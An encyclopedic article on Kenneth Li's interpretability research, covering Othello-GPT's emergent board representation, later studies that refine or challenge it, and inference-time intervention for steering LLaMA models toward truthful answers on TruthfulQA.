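# Kenneth Li on emergent world models and steering language models toward truthfulness

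## Othello-GPT: a model that tracks a board it never sees

Kenneth Li is a computer scientist who studies what language models represent internally and whether changing those representations changes what the models write. According to Li's website, Li completed a PhD at Harvard in May 2025 under Martin Wattenberg, Fernanda Viégas and Hanspeter Pfister, interned at Microsoft Research Asia and Meta AI, and received a Superalignment Fast Grant from OpenAI. The grant was part of a $10 million programme for research on the safety of superhuman AI. According to OpenAI's *Superalignment Fast Grants*, graduate students could get a one-year, $150,000 fellowship, half of it a stipend and half for computing and research.

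Li's dissertation, *Mechanistic Control of Language Models* (2025), argues that a partial account of how language models work already gives "a useful surface for control", though nobody has anything close to a full account. Four case studies support this argument: a network's representation of a game board, a model's internal knowledge, the decay of attention to earlier text over a long conversation, and a chatbot's representation of its user. The board game study came first and bears most directly on an old dispute about what language models learn.

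A language model learns by guessing the next word of a text and adjusting itself after each guess. Some researchers hold that this can only produce surface statistics, meaning correlations between words that do not reflect the process that generated the text. Others suspect that good enough guessing leads a network to build a world model, which Li defines as an understandable internal model of that process. It is hard to tell which view is right using ordinary text, because nobody can write down the complete state of the world behind a web page, but anyone can write down the complete state of a board game.

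### Layers, activations and two ways of examining them

GPT models are transformers, a type of neural network that works on a sequence of tokens. The tokens are words or pieces of words in a chatbot, and moves in Li's experiment. The network turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, components called attention heads gather information from earlier tokens, giving each token a weight, and a small feed-forward network then transforms the result. The numbers a layer computes for a token are called activations. The network uses the last layer's activations to calculate a probability for every possible next token. Training adjusts the network to give a higher probability to the token that actually came next, but no one specifies what the activations in the middle layers should represent.

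Mechanistic interpretability, the field in which Li works, tries to find out what a network's activations represent. Studying Othello-GPT required two of its tools, the probe and the intervention. A probe, one of the field's older tools, is a small classifier that researchers train to read some property from the activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) dates the method's heyday to 2016–2019, when researchers used it to look for properties such as syntactic categories and sentence length in the layers of language networks. In an interview for Scientific American's *How AI Knows Things No One Told It*, Li compared probing to putting an electrode into a brain. In an intervention, researchers change the activations while the network is running and see what happens to the output.

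### Learning the game from move lists

Othello is a two-player game on an eight-by-eight board. Four discs, two black and two white, start in the centre, and Black moves first. Each new disc must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between itself and another of the player's discs, and all the trapped discs change colour. A player with no legal move passes. When neither player can move, the one with more discs wins.

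The flipping makes the game a good test. Suppose a game begins E3, D3, C4. In the layout Li used, the disc on D4 starts out black. White's move to D3 traps it and turns it white, and Black's move to C4 turns it black again. The disc on D4 has changed color twice in three moves, even though "D4" doesn't appear in the move list.

In 2022 Li, with Aspen Hopkins, David Bau and the three advisers, trained an eight-layer GPT model only on lists like this one. The vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square a player can move to (the four centre squares are full from the start). The training data included no rules and no picture of a grid, and the tokens for E3 and E4 did not indicate that the two squares are adjacent.

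The team trained separate copies of the model on two collections of games. One held roughly 140,000 championship games by human players, and the other held 20 million synthetic games in which a computer picked each move at random from the legal ones. The synthetic games contain no strategy, so a model can learn only which moves are legal from them. *Scientific American* wrote that the network became "a nearly perfect player", which is slightly inaccurate, because the copy that was best at making legal moves had no examples of good play to learn from.

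The team fed partial games to the networks and checked whether the move with the highest probability was legal. The error rate was 0.01% for the network trained on synthetic games, 5.17% for the one trained on championship games, and 93.29% for one with random, untrained weights. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) later reported a result close to the original figure for the network that Li released, with a legal move in 58,958 of 58,992 positions (99.94%). Right after a pass, the figure drops to 98.67%. The move list does not mark passes, so only the state of the game shows that the same player is moving twice.

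To test whether the network had simply memorized its 20 million training games, the team built a new training set of the same size. Black has four possible first moves (C5, D6, E3 and F4), and no game in the new set opened with C5. This removed a quarter of the game tree, the branching diagram of every possible game. A network trained on this set still predicted an illegal move only 0.02% of the time when tested on sequences it could not have seen in training. Recall of whole sequences cannot explain that result. Shorter rules of thumb still might, if they carry over from one opening to another, and the team had to examine the network's internal workings to investigate that possibility.

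### Reading the board from the activations

The researchers knew the true board at every position in a game, so they could train probes to recover it. Each of the 64 squares had its own probe, which took the activations at a given layer, a vector *x* of 512 numbers, and classified the square as black, white or empty.

They tried a linear probe and a nonlinear one. For each of the three answers, the linear probe computes a weighted sum of the 512 numbers, then turns the three sums into probabilities with softmax(*Wx*), where *x* is the 512 numbers and *W* holds the weights. The nonlinear probe adds a hidden layer before the final sums, giving softmax(*W*₁ ReLU(*W*₂*x*)), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. This layer lets the probe pick up properties that depend on nonlinear combinations of the numbers.

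The linear probes' error never fell below 20% at any layer, not much better than with an untrained network. The nonlinear probes got down to 1.7% on the synthetic network, against about 26% on an untrained one. When the team repeated the training 100 times with different random seeds, the error rates varied by less than a tenth of a percentage point, so luck does not explain the gap. Li's team concluded that the network represents the board in an essentially nonlinear way. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) overturned that conclusion in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, where they found a linear representation after labelling squares relative to the player whose turn it was.

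A probe can read three quarters of the board from a network with random weights because such a network scrambles its input without destroying it, and the list of moves already reveals much of the board. For example, a square outside the centre that nobody has played on is empty. *How High Is 0.6?* calculates how much of the board one could predict if no disc ever flipped, and treats only accuracy above that baseline as evidence that a network computes the flips. An error rate of 1.7% therefore has to be judged against that baseline, not against blind guessing among three options.

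The probes could read a square's state most easily when it had held for some moves but not too many, so the representation seems to update slowly after a flip and weaken over time. The team also plotted the weights of the probes for the 64 squares as points in three dimensions. Neighbouring squares landed near each other, in a shape that Li likened to a cloth draped over a ball. The untrained network's grid was jumbled but not completely random, and the picture is weak evidence on its own.

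One worry about the probe results is that a nonlinear probe can do some computing of its own. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook treatment, raises the possibility that the probe, not Othello-GPT, worked out the board. The untrained baseline partly answers this. When the same kind of probe reads the activations of a random network given the same games, it gets about a quarter of the squares wrong. If the probe could work out the flips from any scrambled record of the moves, it should have succeeded there too.

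The other worry, which is harder to address with any kind of probe, is that the network may not use the information a probe finds. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, a review of the method, calls this disconnect between the probe and the original network a main limitation, since good probe accuracy shows only that the activations contain the information. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) adds that researchers can successfully train probes on activations with no causal connection to the output. Suppose, for example, that the activations split into two halves, that the first half encodes the board perfectly, and that every later layer uses only the second half. The probe would score 100%, but erasing the board from the first half would not change any of the network's predictions.

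### Changing the board and watching the moves

Researchers can test this by changing the network's internal representation of the board and checking whether the predicted moves change with it.

1. Run the network on a partial game up to a chosen layer, and take the activation vector *x* for the latest move.
2. Pick a square and a new state for it. In one of Li's examples, E6 goes from black to white. Call the edited board *B*′.
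3. Measure how far the probes' reading of *x* is from *B*′, using a loss *L* that is large when the reading is wrong. Then shift *x* a little in the direction that lowers the loss, *x* ← *x* − α ∂*L*/∂*x*, with α setting the step size, and repeat. This is gradient descent, the method that trains neural networks, except that here the weights stay fixed and only the activations move.
4. Put the altered vector back and let the network compute the next layer. Repeat the edit there, and at every layer after it.
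5. Compare the moves that the network now predicts with the moves that would be legal on *B*′.

Step 4 repeats the edit at later layers because each edit changes only the activations for the latest move. The activations for earlier moves still encode the old board, and attention heads in later layers draw on them. In one case, the team flipped the disc on C4, and the probes read the original colour again one layer up. The new colour persisted after further edits at later layers. Starting at the fourth layer, and so editing five of the eight, worked best. The lowest layers don't yet hold a reliable board to edit, and starting near the top leaves too few layers to turn the new board into new moves.

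The team tested this on 1,000 positions that legal play can reach. If a board has *N* legal moves after the edit, the error is the number of illegal moves among the network's *N* most probable moves, plus the number of legal moves left out. Measured against the edited board, the average error was 2.68 without the intervention and 0.12 with it. Every mistake counts twice, because each illegal move on the list displaces a legal one. An average of 0.12 therefore means that the predictions matched the edited board exactly in at least about 94% of cases.

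A second set of 1,000 cases used boards that no legal game can produce, such as boards with two disconnected clumps of discs. Here the error fell from 2.59 to 0.06. This is the stronger result because surface statistics can't easily explain it. No move list leads to such a board, so the training data held no statistics about what follows it, yet the predictions still obeyed the rules of Othello. Changing activations at random might well spoil the predictions, but there is no obvious reason why it would produce the legal moves for one particular board.

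Li's later paper with Viégas and Wattenberg, *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025), proposes general criteria for what such an experiment has to show. It starts with a simple function that maps a network's activations to a simplified state of the world, then adds three conditions to exclude trivial cases. The world model must be learned, meaning that no equally simple function could read it directly from the input. It must be emergent, meaning that it can't be read directly from the output either. Othello-GPT is trained to predict moves, whereas a network trained to report the board would naturally represent the board internally. The world model must also be causal, so that changing it changes some aspect of the output in a predictable way. The definition deliberately ignores how well a network performs, since a big enough lookup table could play tic-tac-toe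 flawlessly without modelling anything. It also allows for approximation, and Li and colleagues accept that Othello-GPT mixes its board model with brittle heuristics, so the board model explains only part of the network's behaviour.

The same editing technique can also explain single predictions. If the network gives a high probability to D6, for example, the contribution of the disc on D4 is the difference in that probability between a normal run and a run with D4 flipped in the activations. Repeating this for each disc and colouring the board by the results produces what the team called a latent saliency map. It is "latent" because it works on the network's internal representation of the board, whereas most saliency methods work on the input.

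For the synthetic network, the maps mostly highlight the discs that make the move legal, which are the trapped discs and the friendly disc at the far end of the line. For the championship network, they also highlight many other squares, as one would expect if good moves depend on the whole position. The maps can miss a disc's contribution when a move traps discs along several lines, because flipping a disc in one line leaves the move legal.

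### The crow on the windowsill

Li retold the experiment for a general audience in a January 2023 essay in The Gradient, *Do Large Language Models learn world models or just surface statistics?* It opens with a parable that Li credits to Wattenberg. Two friends play Othello by a window and call out their moves. A crow outside, which cannot see the board, begins to call out moves that are almost all legal. One day the host finds two kinds of birdseed on the windowsill, laid out in a grid that matches the current game. One of the friends then distracts the crow and rearranges some of the seeds, and the crow's next call is legal only on the rearranged board. Finding the seeds corresponds to probing the model, and rearranging them corresponds to the intervention.

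Li cares about this question because it bears on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act in line with human values. Li argues that if researchers cannot tell whether a language model relies on a world model or on surface statistics, they will struggle to align it and to remove the spurious correlations it has learned. Such correlations can hold throughout the training data and then fail in a new situation.

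Li's guess, given to Scientific American, is that a network trained only to predict moves comes to represent the board because the rules are the most compact description of a large set of game records. Wattenberg made a similar point in Scientific American's *How Does ChatGPT Think?*, saying that it is often easier to have a model of the world than to do without one. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiment did not test either.

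In the essay, Li leaves open whether the crow is intelligent or understands anything about the game, and claims only that it has a representation of the position that people can interpret and control. The AI researcher Andrew Ng goes further on the same evidence. In *Does AI Understand the World?*, he grants that science has no agreed test for understanding, but he calls Othello-GPT a compelling demonstration that language models build world models and is comfortable saying that they understand the world to some extent. Li and colleagues wrote in 2025 that asking whether a network "understands" its input is likely to cause misunderstandings.

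The essay says the experiment supports the view that "these language models" develop world models and rely on them. That is a fair description of Othello-GPT, but a chatbot is very different, and Li points out many of the differences. The researchers knew in advance that they were looking for 64 squares with three possible states each, and they had a complete set of rules to check the answers against. The board also sums up everything in the move list that matters for the next move (statisticians call this a sufficient statistic), so there was a single compact thing to find. Li writes that for a real language model, we know at best a small fraction of the world model behind the text. Without the rest, it is hard to say which activations to edit, or how to check that an edit to one part of the model's world has left the others unchanged.

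## What later studies made of the Othello result

Li's probes had classified each square as black, white or empty. Nanda and colleagues' correction was to use mine, yours or empty instead, where "mine" means the colour of the player about to move. With those labels, linear probes worked almost perfectly on the same network.

### Why ownership works and colour fails

To anyone who knows whose turn it is, the two sets of labels carry the same information. They behave very differently during a game, though. Here are two discs in the opening E3, D3, C4:

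| Move just played | Next to move | Disc on E3 | Disc on D4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| E3 | White | black, yours | black, yours |
| D3 | Black | black, mine | white, yours |
| C4 | White | black, yours | black, yours |

The disc on E3 stays black but switches between "yours" and "mine" with every turn. The disc on D4 changes colour twice and is "yours" each time. Colour therefore depends on both whether the disc is yours or mine and whose turn it is, and a linear probe can't combine these two facts in the right way.

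Let *m* be 1 if a disc belongs to the player to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let *t* be 1 if Black is to move and −1 if White is. The disc is black when *m* × *t* = 1 and white when *m* × *t* = −1. Suppose the activations hold *m* and *t* along two separate directions. A linear probe for colour then needs numbers *a*, *b* and *c* that make *am* + *bt* + *c* positive for every black disc and negative for every white one. The two black cases give *a* + *b* + *c* and −*a* − *b* + *c*, which add up to 2*c*, so *c* must be positive. The two white cases also add up to 2*c*, so *c* must be negative too, which is impossible. A probe with a hidden layer can compute the product, which explains why Li's nonlinear probes succeeded.

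Nanda and colleagues found that linear colour probes levelled off at about 75% accuracy, while linear mine/yours probes reached 99.6%. The no-flips baseline in *How High Is 0.6?*, which ignores flipped pieces, scores about 80%, higher than the linear colour probe. The mine/yours probe covers about 98% of the distance between that baseline and a perfect score.

The linear representation also makes the board easier to edit. Nanda and colleagues added a multiple of one probe direction, such as the "mine" direction for D4, to the activations at each layer, whereas Li had used gradient descent. The average number of errors in the predicted moves fell from 2.72 to 0.10, against 0.12 with Li's method. Erasing a disc worked even better, with 0.02 errors against 0.11. Baldwin (2024), in *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, rebuilt the linear probes and got near-perfect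 edits.

The linear result overturned the claim that the representation is essentially nonlinear, but strengthened the claim that the network has a board representation which affects its moves. It also largely removed the worry that the probe, rather than the network, was computing the board state. The AI researcher Melanie Mitchell writes in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* that Li's original evidence was unimpressive for that reason. The linear result changed Mitchell's mind, and Mitchell and collaborators tried to disprove it but failed.

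Nanda and colleagues draw the more general lesson that researchers can project their own preconceptions onto a network. Othello is symmetrical between the players, so a network that has to find legal moves for whoever is next can use one set of rules for both if it classifies discs as "mine" and "yours". To a person looking at the board, the obvious categories are black and white.

### Chess, and an estimate of who is playing

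Othello-GPT's best results came from training on games of random legal moves, whereas people don't choose words at random when they write. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (2024), Karvonen wrote that the linear methods had worked poorly on the Othello network trained on human games. Karvonen suspected that this network had too little data, and turned to chess, where billions of human games are available online.

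Karvonen trained two GPT models, with 25 million and 50 million parameters (adjustable weights), on 16 million chess games from Lichess, about 120 times as many games as in Li's championship collection. The models read games in standard notation one character at a time, so they had to learn even that "Nf3" is a move. The larger model made legal moves 99.8% of the time and scored 64% against the weakest setting of the chess engine Stockfish. Memorized games can't account for this, because by the tenth turn, none of the games in a sample of 100 matched a game in the training data.

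A chess square has 13 possible states, because it can be empty or hold one of six kinds of piece from either side. Linear probes using the mine/yours labelling identified the state correctly 99.6% of the time, compared with about 75% on an untrained network. Karvonen then deleted pieces from the model's internal board by subtracting a probe direction, and checked whether its next moves were legal without the missing piece. They were legal 92% of the time, up from about 41% without the edit, since the unedited model often moved the piece that should have been missing. This is good evidence that the model uses its board representation to choose moves, but the edits were less precise than in Othello, because deleting one pawn also blurred the model's representation of the others.

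A model will predict moves in human games better if it can tell how good the players are. Karvonen trained another linear probe to separate players rated below 1550 from those rated above 2050 on the Elo scale, the standard measure of chess strength. The probe was right 90.5% of the time, compared with 69.3% for a probe on an untrained network.

Karvonen could also change this estimate. Subtracting the average activations in 2,000 low-skill games from the average in 2,000 high-skill games gives a "skill vector". In normal games, adding this vector raised the larger model's score against Stockfish only slightly, from 69.6% to 72.3%, while subtracting it cut the score to 11.9%. Adding it helped most in games that began with 20 random moves, where the score rose from 16.7% to 43.2%. Karvonen's explanation is that a random opening looks like the work of weak players, so the model predicts more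 weak moves. The skill probe did classify 99.4% of such games as low-skill.

That makes Chess-GPT a closer analogy to a language model than Othello-GPT is. Ordinary text has authors worth modelling, unlike random Othello games, and Chess-GPT learned a property of the players that the game records don't include.

### The same game in seven language models

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, asked whether the result depends on Li's particular network. They trained seven language models (GPT-2, BART, T5, Flan-T5, Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5) on Li's two collections of games. After training on the full synthetic collection, all seven predicted an illegal next move less than 0.1% of the time. When the models had to predict two moves in a row, their error rates rose to between 2.8% and 6.2%. Earlier training on ordinary language often made the models worse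 at Othello.

Yuan and Søgaard tested whether different models had arrived at similar representations, rather than using probes to look for a board. They learned a linear map from one model's final-layer activations to another's and measured how closely the mapped activations matched the second model's. The average cosine similarity, which is 100% for vectors pointing in the same direction, ranged from 69% to 97%. They consider this much stronger evidence for a world model than the earlier probe results.

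That claim is hard to accept. Two models could align because both represent the board, or because both rely on the same rules of thumb. The models compared were also trained on only 20,000 synthetic games and still chose illegal moves between 24% and 38% of the time, so whatever they shared can't have been an accurate model of the game. Yuan and Søgaard made no causal edits either. Their study does establish that more than one architecture can learn to make legal Othello moves from move lists.

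### A bag of heuristics

A probe can find a board in the activations without showing how the network computed it. In 2024, students in a training programme run by Nanda studied this computation in a post called *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*. According to Mitchell, they found many independent rules, each tied to a small part of the board, and no single procedure for flipping discs. One neuron, for example, implements roughly this rule: if someone has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, mark B4, C4 and D4 as yours. The rule is sometimes wrong, and other rules contradict it, but together the rules nearly always produce the right board.

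Mitchell compares this to Ptolemy's astronomy, which predicted the planets fairly well by adding more and more epicycles. Mitchell's definition requires a world model to be causal, abstract and efficient to use. Othello-GPT's board is causal and relevant to its task, but nobody has shown that it is abstract or efficient. Mitchell concludes that there is not yet strong evidence for abstract world models in large language models, and suspects that collections of heuristics make networks brittle in new situations.

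An earlier finding by Nanda and colleagues fits this picture. They compared the first layer at which the probes had all 64 squares right with the first layer at which the network's own predictions had all the legal moves right. If the network always computed the board before the moves, the board would be right first. From about move 30 onward, the moves were often right first, even when the probes had to be right only about the squares that make each move legal. Late in the game, few squares are empty and most of them are legal moves, so a shortcut may be enough to predict the moves.

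The shortcuts don't replace the board representation, however. When Nanda and colleagues edited that representation in the second half of games, the average error still fell from 1.99 to 0.11, which would not have happened if the network had stopped using it by then. They hypothesize that several mechanisms run side by side.

Othello-GPT's architecture also gives a reason to expect heuristics. The network has eight layers and a game can last 60 moves, so it can't update the board one move at a time, as a person would. It has to work out the current position from the whole move list in a few parallel steps. One commenter on the students' post argues that a bag of heuristics may be close to the best solution under that constraint.

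Much of the remaining disagreement is about definitions. Li's definition of a world model requires a representation that one can read and edit. A board representation assembled from hundreds of local rules meets that definition but fails Mitchell's stricter one, under which a model should also work in new situations. Mitchell's example is Othello on a ten-by-ten board, which is a particularly hard test for this network because it has no tokens for the extra squares.

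### Do two routes to the same board lead to the same predictions?

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), by Vafa, Chen and colleagues, tests a model's behaviour rather than its activations. It begins by showing that a high rate of legal moves can be weak evidence of a world model. Its example is a version of Connect Four with seven columns and 1,000 rows, in which play continues until the grid is full. Columns are rarely full, so a program that picks one at random will make a legal move in more than 99% of positions, even though it has no information about the grid.

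Their alternative draws on the Myhill–Nerode theorem, a classic result about formal languages. If two sequences of moves lead to the same position, exactly the same continuations are legal after both. If they lead to different positions, some continuation is legal after one and illegal after the other, though it may take many moves for the difference to appear. This gives three scores:

- **Compression precision.** Take two move sequences that reach the same board. Sample continuations that the network considers likely after the first, and check that it gives every move in them a probability above 1% after the second too. A single failure counts as a zero for that pair.
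- **Distinction precision.** Take two sequences that reach different boards. Of the continuations that the network allows after the first but not the second, count the share for which the rules of the game agree.
- **Distinction recall.** For the same kind of pair, take the continuations that the rules allow only after the first sequence, and count the share that the network separates correctly.

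Vafa and colleagues ran the test on the networks Li had released. They also sometimes replaced a network's chosen move with another legal one, which they called a "detour", and checked whether the network could still finish the game legally.

| Network | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall | Legal games when 10% of moves are random detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.14 | not reported |
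| Championship games | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 | 5% |
| Synthetic games | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 97% |

This work strongly supports the claim that the main Othello network has a world model, although people often cite it as evidence against world models in language models. That network, trained on synthetic games, passes a demanding test that doesn't use probes. The championship network fails the same test badly, even though it chose legal moves about 95% of the time in Li's own test.

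The compression score is a little unfair to a network trained on human games. As Chess-GPT shows, the route to a position can reveal how strong the players are, so a good predictor may rightly predict different moves after different routes to the same board. This doesn't explain the detour result, in which the championship network went on to make illegal moves. More likely causes are the small size of the collection and the narrow range of positions that good players reach.

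The same pattern appeared in a larger experiment with taxi routes in Manhattan. Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions, and the networks chose a legal turn almost every time. But when the researchers reconstructed the street map implied by the networks' routes, it contained streets running in impossible directions. A network trained on shortest paths produced valid routes 99% of the time without detours, but only 8% of the time when one turn in ten was a random detour. A network trained on random walks through the city always produced valid routes with the same detours, although its compression precision was only 0.50. Whether a network learns a usable map seems to depend heavily on how broadly its training data cover the possible states.

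They also tested general-purpose language models on small seating puzzles. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle, but its compression precision was only 0.21, meaning it often accepted different further clues after two equivalent sets of clues. GPT-4 is long out of date, so this score doesn't show what current models can do.

### Planets without gravity

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, examined what a network can learn next instead of what it predicts. Kepler could predict where the planets would be, and Newton's laws later explained why and applied to much else. The researchers reason that a network that has found the underlying law should need only a little extra training to use it in a new task.

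They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, and its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in planetary positions. They then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on each planet, and used a program that searches for formulas to find the law behind its answers. In Newton's law, the force is proportional to the product of the two masses and inversely proportional to the square of the distance. The program found a different, meaningless formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One included the cosine of the cosine of a multiple of one mass. The same procedure recovered Newton's law from a model that was given the true masses, positions and velocities as input.

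The task could explain part of this failure. When a sun is far heavier than its planet, the planet's mass has almost no effect on its path, so a record of positions may not contain enough information to work out the force. But the positions do contain the distance, and the formulas lacked even the inverse-square dependence on distance.

For Othello, Vafa and colleagues repeatedly trained networks on small datasets that gave each board a random label, 0 or 1. A network that relies on the board should give the same label to any two move sequences that reach the same position. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the transformer scored 0.70, no better than one with no previous Othello training. When they trained networks to output the board, the incorrect boards often had exactly the same legal moves as the real ones, so the networks had recovered "enough of" the board to find the next move.

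This result is compatible with Li's. Li's interventions show that Othello-GPT uses a board representation to predict moves, while Vafa and colleagues measure whether a network relies on the board when it learns something else. Training on legal moves does little to make a network keep details that don't affect which moves are legal. The networks in the 2025 study were also less accurate than Li's. Their top choice was legal about 90% of the time, compared with 99.99% for Li's. The study still weakens the inference from Othello-GPT that a network that predicts a system well has learned the system's laws in a form it can apply elsewhere.

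### From board games to language

Recent studies mostly accept that Othello-GPT represents the board and examine the details. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) points out that using a separate probe for every square misses part of the structure, because squares and colours are distinct concepts. *MetaOthello* (2026) trains networks on several variants of the game at once to study how one network handles more than one world model. *Emergent World Beliefs* (2025) extends the approach to poker, where the moves don't determine the full state of the game because of chance and hidden cards. In philosophy, *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) uses Othello-GPT as an example of a system that learns an internal model of a game's rules and board.

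Other evidence suggests that game-playing networks learn more than heuristics. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues found that Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess engine, represents the best future moves, and that in some positions its choice of move depends on those representations. Leela is not a language model and was built to win at chess, so the finding is stronger evidence about what transformers can learn than about what they will learn from predicting text.

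Othello-GPT, Chess-GPT, the taxi networks and the planetary network are all small models that learned one narrow kind of sequence. Their failures don't show that current AI systems have the same limits, because current systems are far larger and learn from far more varied data. The representation of the board inside Othello-GPT also doesn't prove that a chatbot has a model of the world.

Evidence from language models themselves is more mixed. *How High Is 0.6?* rechecks a well-known finding that the coordinates of named places can be read from the activations of Llama 2, a language model released in 2023. The spelling of a place name alone accounts for 61% of the variation in coordinates worldwide and 46% within the United States. Probes on Llama 2 explained between 63% and 77% of the variation that spelling did not. For locations within New York City, the probes did no better than spelling,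 so they provide no evidence that the model has a map of the city.

These results come from probes alone, so they have the same weakness as Li's first experiment did before the interventions. They show that Llama 2's activations contain rough coordinates for the world's cities, but not that the model uses them to answer geography questions.

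## Steering models toward true and less toxic answers

To study truthfulness, Li both read and changed a language model's activations, as in the Othello experiment. In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) studied LLaMA-7B, an early open language model with 7 billion parameters. They reported that probes on its activations could tell true answers from false ones about 40 percentage points more often than the model itself gave true answers. Li and Oam Patel, the equal first authors, concluded that the model in some sense "knows" answers it doesn't give, and they designed inference-time intervention (ITI) to bring those answers out.

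The 40-point gap somewhat overstates the mismatch, because a probe only sorts answers into true and false and would get about half of them right by guessing. A model that has to write its own answer can't expect to be right half the time by chance.

### How the method works

The labelled answers come from *TruthfulQA* (2021), a benchmark by Lin, Hilton and Evans. Its 817 questions target things that people often get wrong. One question, for instance, plays on the myth that medieval scholars believed in a flat Earth. ITI uses the benchmark as follows:

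1. Pair each question with its listed answers, on average 3.2 true and 4.1 false ones. This gives 5,918 question-and-answer pairs, each with a true or false label.
2. Run every pair through the model and record the output of each attention head at the last token. LLaMA-7B has 1,024 heads, 32 in each of its 32 layers.
3. Train one linear probe per head on four fifths of the pairs, and test it on the rest. Many heads do no better than chance. The best one, in the 14th layer, reaches 83.3%.
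4. Keep the *K* heads with the most accurate probes and leave the others alone.
5. For each of these heads, average the activations for true answers and for false answers. The vector from the false average to the true average is the head's truthful direction.
6. While the model writes an answer, push each chosen head's output along its truthful direction at every token.

For a single layer *l*, the attention step becomes:

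*x*ₗ₊₁ = *x*ₗ + Σₕ *Q*ₗʰ ( Attₗʰ(*P*ₗʰ *x*ₗ) + *α* *σ*ₗʰ *θ*ₗʰ )

Here *x*ₗ is the vector that enters the layer for the current token, and the sum runs over the layer's heads *h*. The matrix *P*ₗʰ maps the vector into the head's smaller space, Att gathers information from earlier tokens, and *Q*ₗʰ maps the result back. ITI adds only the last term, where *θ*ₗʰ is the truthful direction (zero for heads that ITI leaves alone), *σ*ₗʰ is the standard deviation of the head's activations along that direction, and *α* sets how many standard deviations to add. The team had no theory for choosing *K* and *α*, so they searched for good values and settled on *K* = 48 heads and *α* = 15 for LLaMA-7B.

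The added term is the same for every token and question, so a developer can store it in the model's weights once, and the edited model runs as fast as the original.

The choice of direction matters a lot. In one comparison on LLaMA-7B, the true\*informative score was 30.5 without any intervention and 31.2 with a push in a random direction, so just disturbing the model doesn't help. Pushing along the probe's own weights raised the score to 34.8, but pushing along the difference between the averages for true and false answers raised it to 42.3, so the direction that best separates true from false answers is not the best one to push along.

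### What it gained and what it cost

The true\*informative score multiplies the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones. Without the second factor, a model could get a perfect score by answering "I have no comment" every time. Dividing the score by truthfulness gives the implied informativeness:

| Model | True\*informative | Truthful | Implied informative | Cross-entropy loss |
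|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 30.5 | 31.6 | 97% | 2.16 |
| LLaMA-7B + ITI | 43.5 | 49.1 | 89% | 2.48 |
| LLaMA-7B + few-shot prompting | 49.5 | 49.5 | 100% | not reported |
| LLaMA-7B + both | 51.4 | 53.5 | 96% | not reported |
| Alpaca | 32.5 | 32.7 | 99% | 2.56 |
| Alpaca + ITI | 65.1 | 66.6 | 98% | 2.92 |
| Vicuna | 51.5 | 55.6 | 93% | 2.63 |
| Vicuna + ITI | 74.0 | 88.6 | 84% | 3.36 |

Alpaca and Vicuna are versions of LLaMA trained further to follow instructions. The paper's headline result is Alpaca's rise from 32.5 to 65.1. These are true\*informative scores, though the abstract describes the rise as a gain in truthfulness.

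The trade-off is clearer with Vicuna. Out of 100 questions, its truthful answers rose from about 56 to 89, while its informative answers fell from about 93 to 84. The combined score rose because the gain in truthfulness outweighed the loss in informativeness.

But Vicuna's cross-entropy loss on ordinary web text rose by 0.73. Loss is a logarithm, so the probability Vicuna gave to the correct next token roughly halved on average. That is a lot of damage for a method that Li and colleagues call minimally invasive. Alpaca's loss rose by 0.36, which corresponds to a drop in probability of about 30%.

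The LLaMA-7B rows compare methods that could use only 5% of the benchmark's questions. Few-shot prompting, which puts some questions with correct answers before the new one, beat ITI by six points. Using ITI together with few-shot prompting added another two points.

The team also applied the directions found on TruthfulQA, unchanged, to three other benchmarks. Accuracy rose from 46.6% to 51.3% on Natural Questions (real Google queries), from 89.6% to 91.1% on TriviaQA, and from 35.7% to 40.2% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. The Natural Questions test offered one true answer and one false answer written by GPT-4, so both scores are close to the 50% expected from guessing. Li and colleagues present ITI as one possible part of a broader approach to ensuring truthful answers, and don't claim it is nearly enough by itself.

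### What the "truthful" direction might be

The experiment shows that a direction in LLaMA-7B's activations separates true from false TruthfulQA answers, and that shifting the activations along it changes what the model writes. It does not establish that this direction represents the model's knowledge of the truth. Li and colleagues stress that the benchmark covers only one aspect of truth, the avoidance of common misconceptions. A direction learned from it could also reflect other features that tend to accompany its true answers, such as a sceptical tone.

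Critics have found shortcuts in TruthfulQA, though not all of them affect ITI. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a simple decision tree could in theory score 79.6% on the original multiple-choice version without seeing the questions. Wrong options are often paraphrases of one another, so the tree can find the right answer by picking the odd one out. The benchmark's creators replied in *New, Improved Multiple-Choice TruthfulQA* that this trick works when a model sees all the options at once, but that their original procedure scored each answer separately by its probability. Li's team used the original procedure, and their main score comes from answers the model writes itself, so this shortcut can't explain their results.

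The wording of the answers is a more serious problem. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on six surface features of an answer, including its length, hedging and number of negations. It picked out true answers 68.9% of the time without seeing the question. According to the paper's project page, 25% of true answers open with a negation, against 6% of false ones. ITI's best probe is more accurate than this classifier, so it probably detects more than style, but some of its accuracy could come from the same cues. If so, ITI might work partly by making the model answer "no" more often, which raises scores on a benchmark full of myths. Namjoo and colleagues did not test ITI's probes, so this remains a suspicion.

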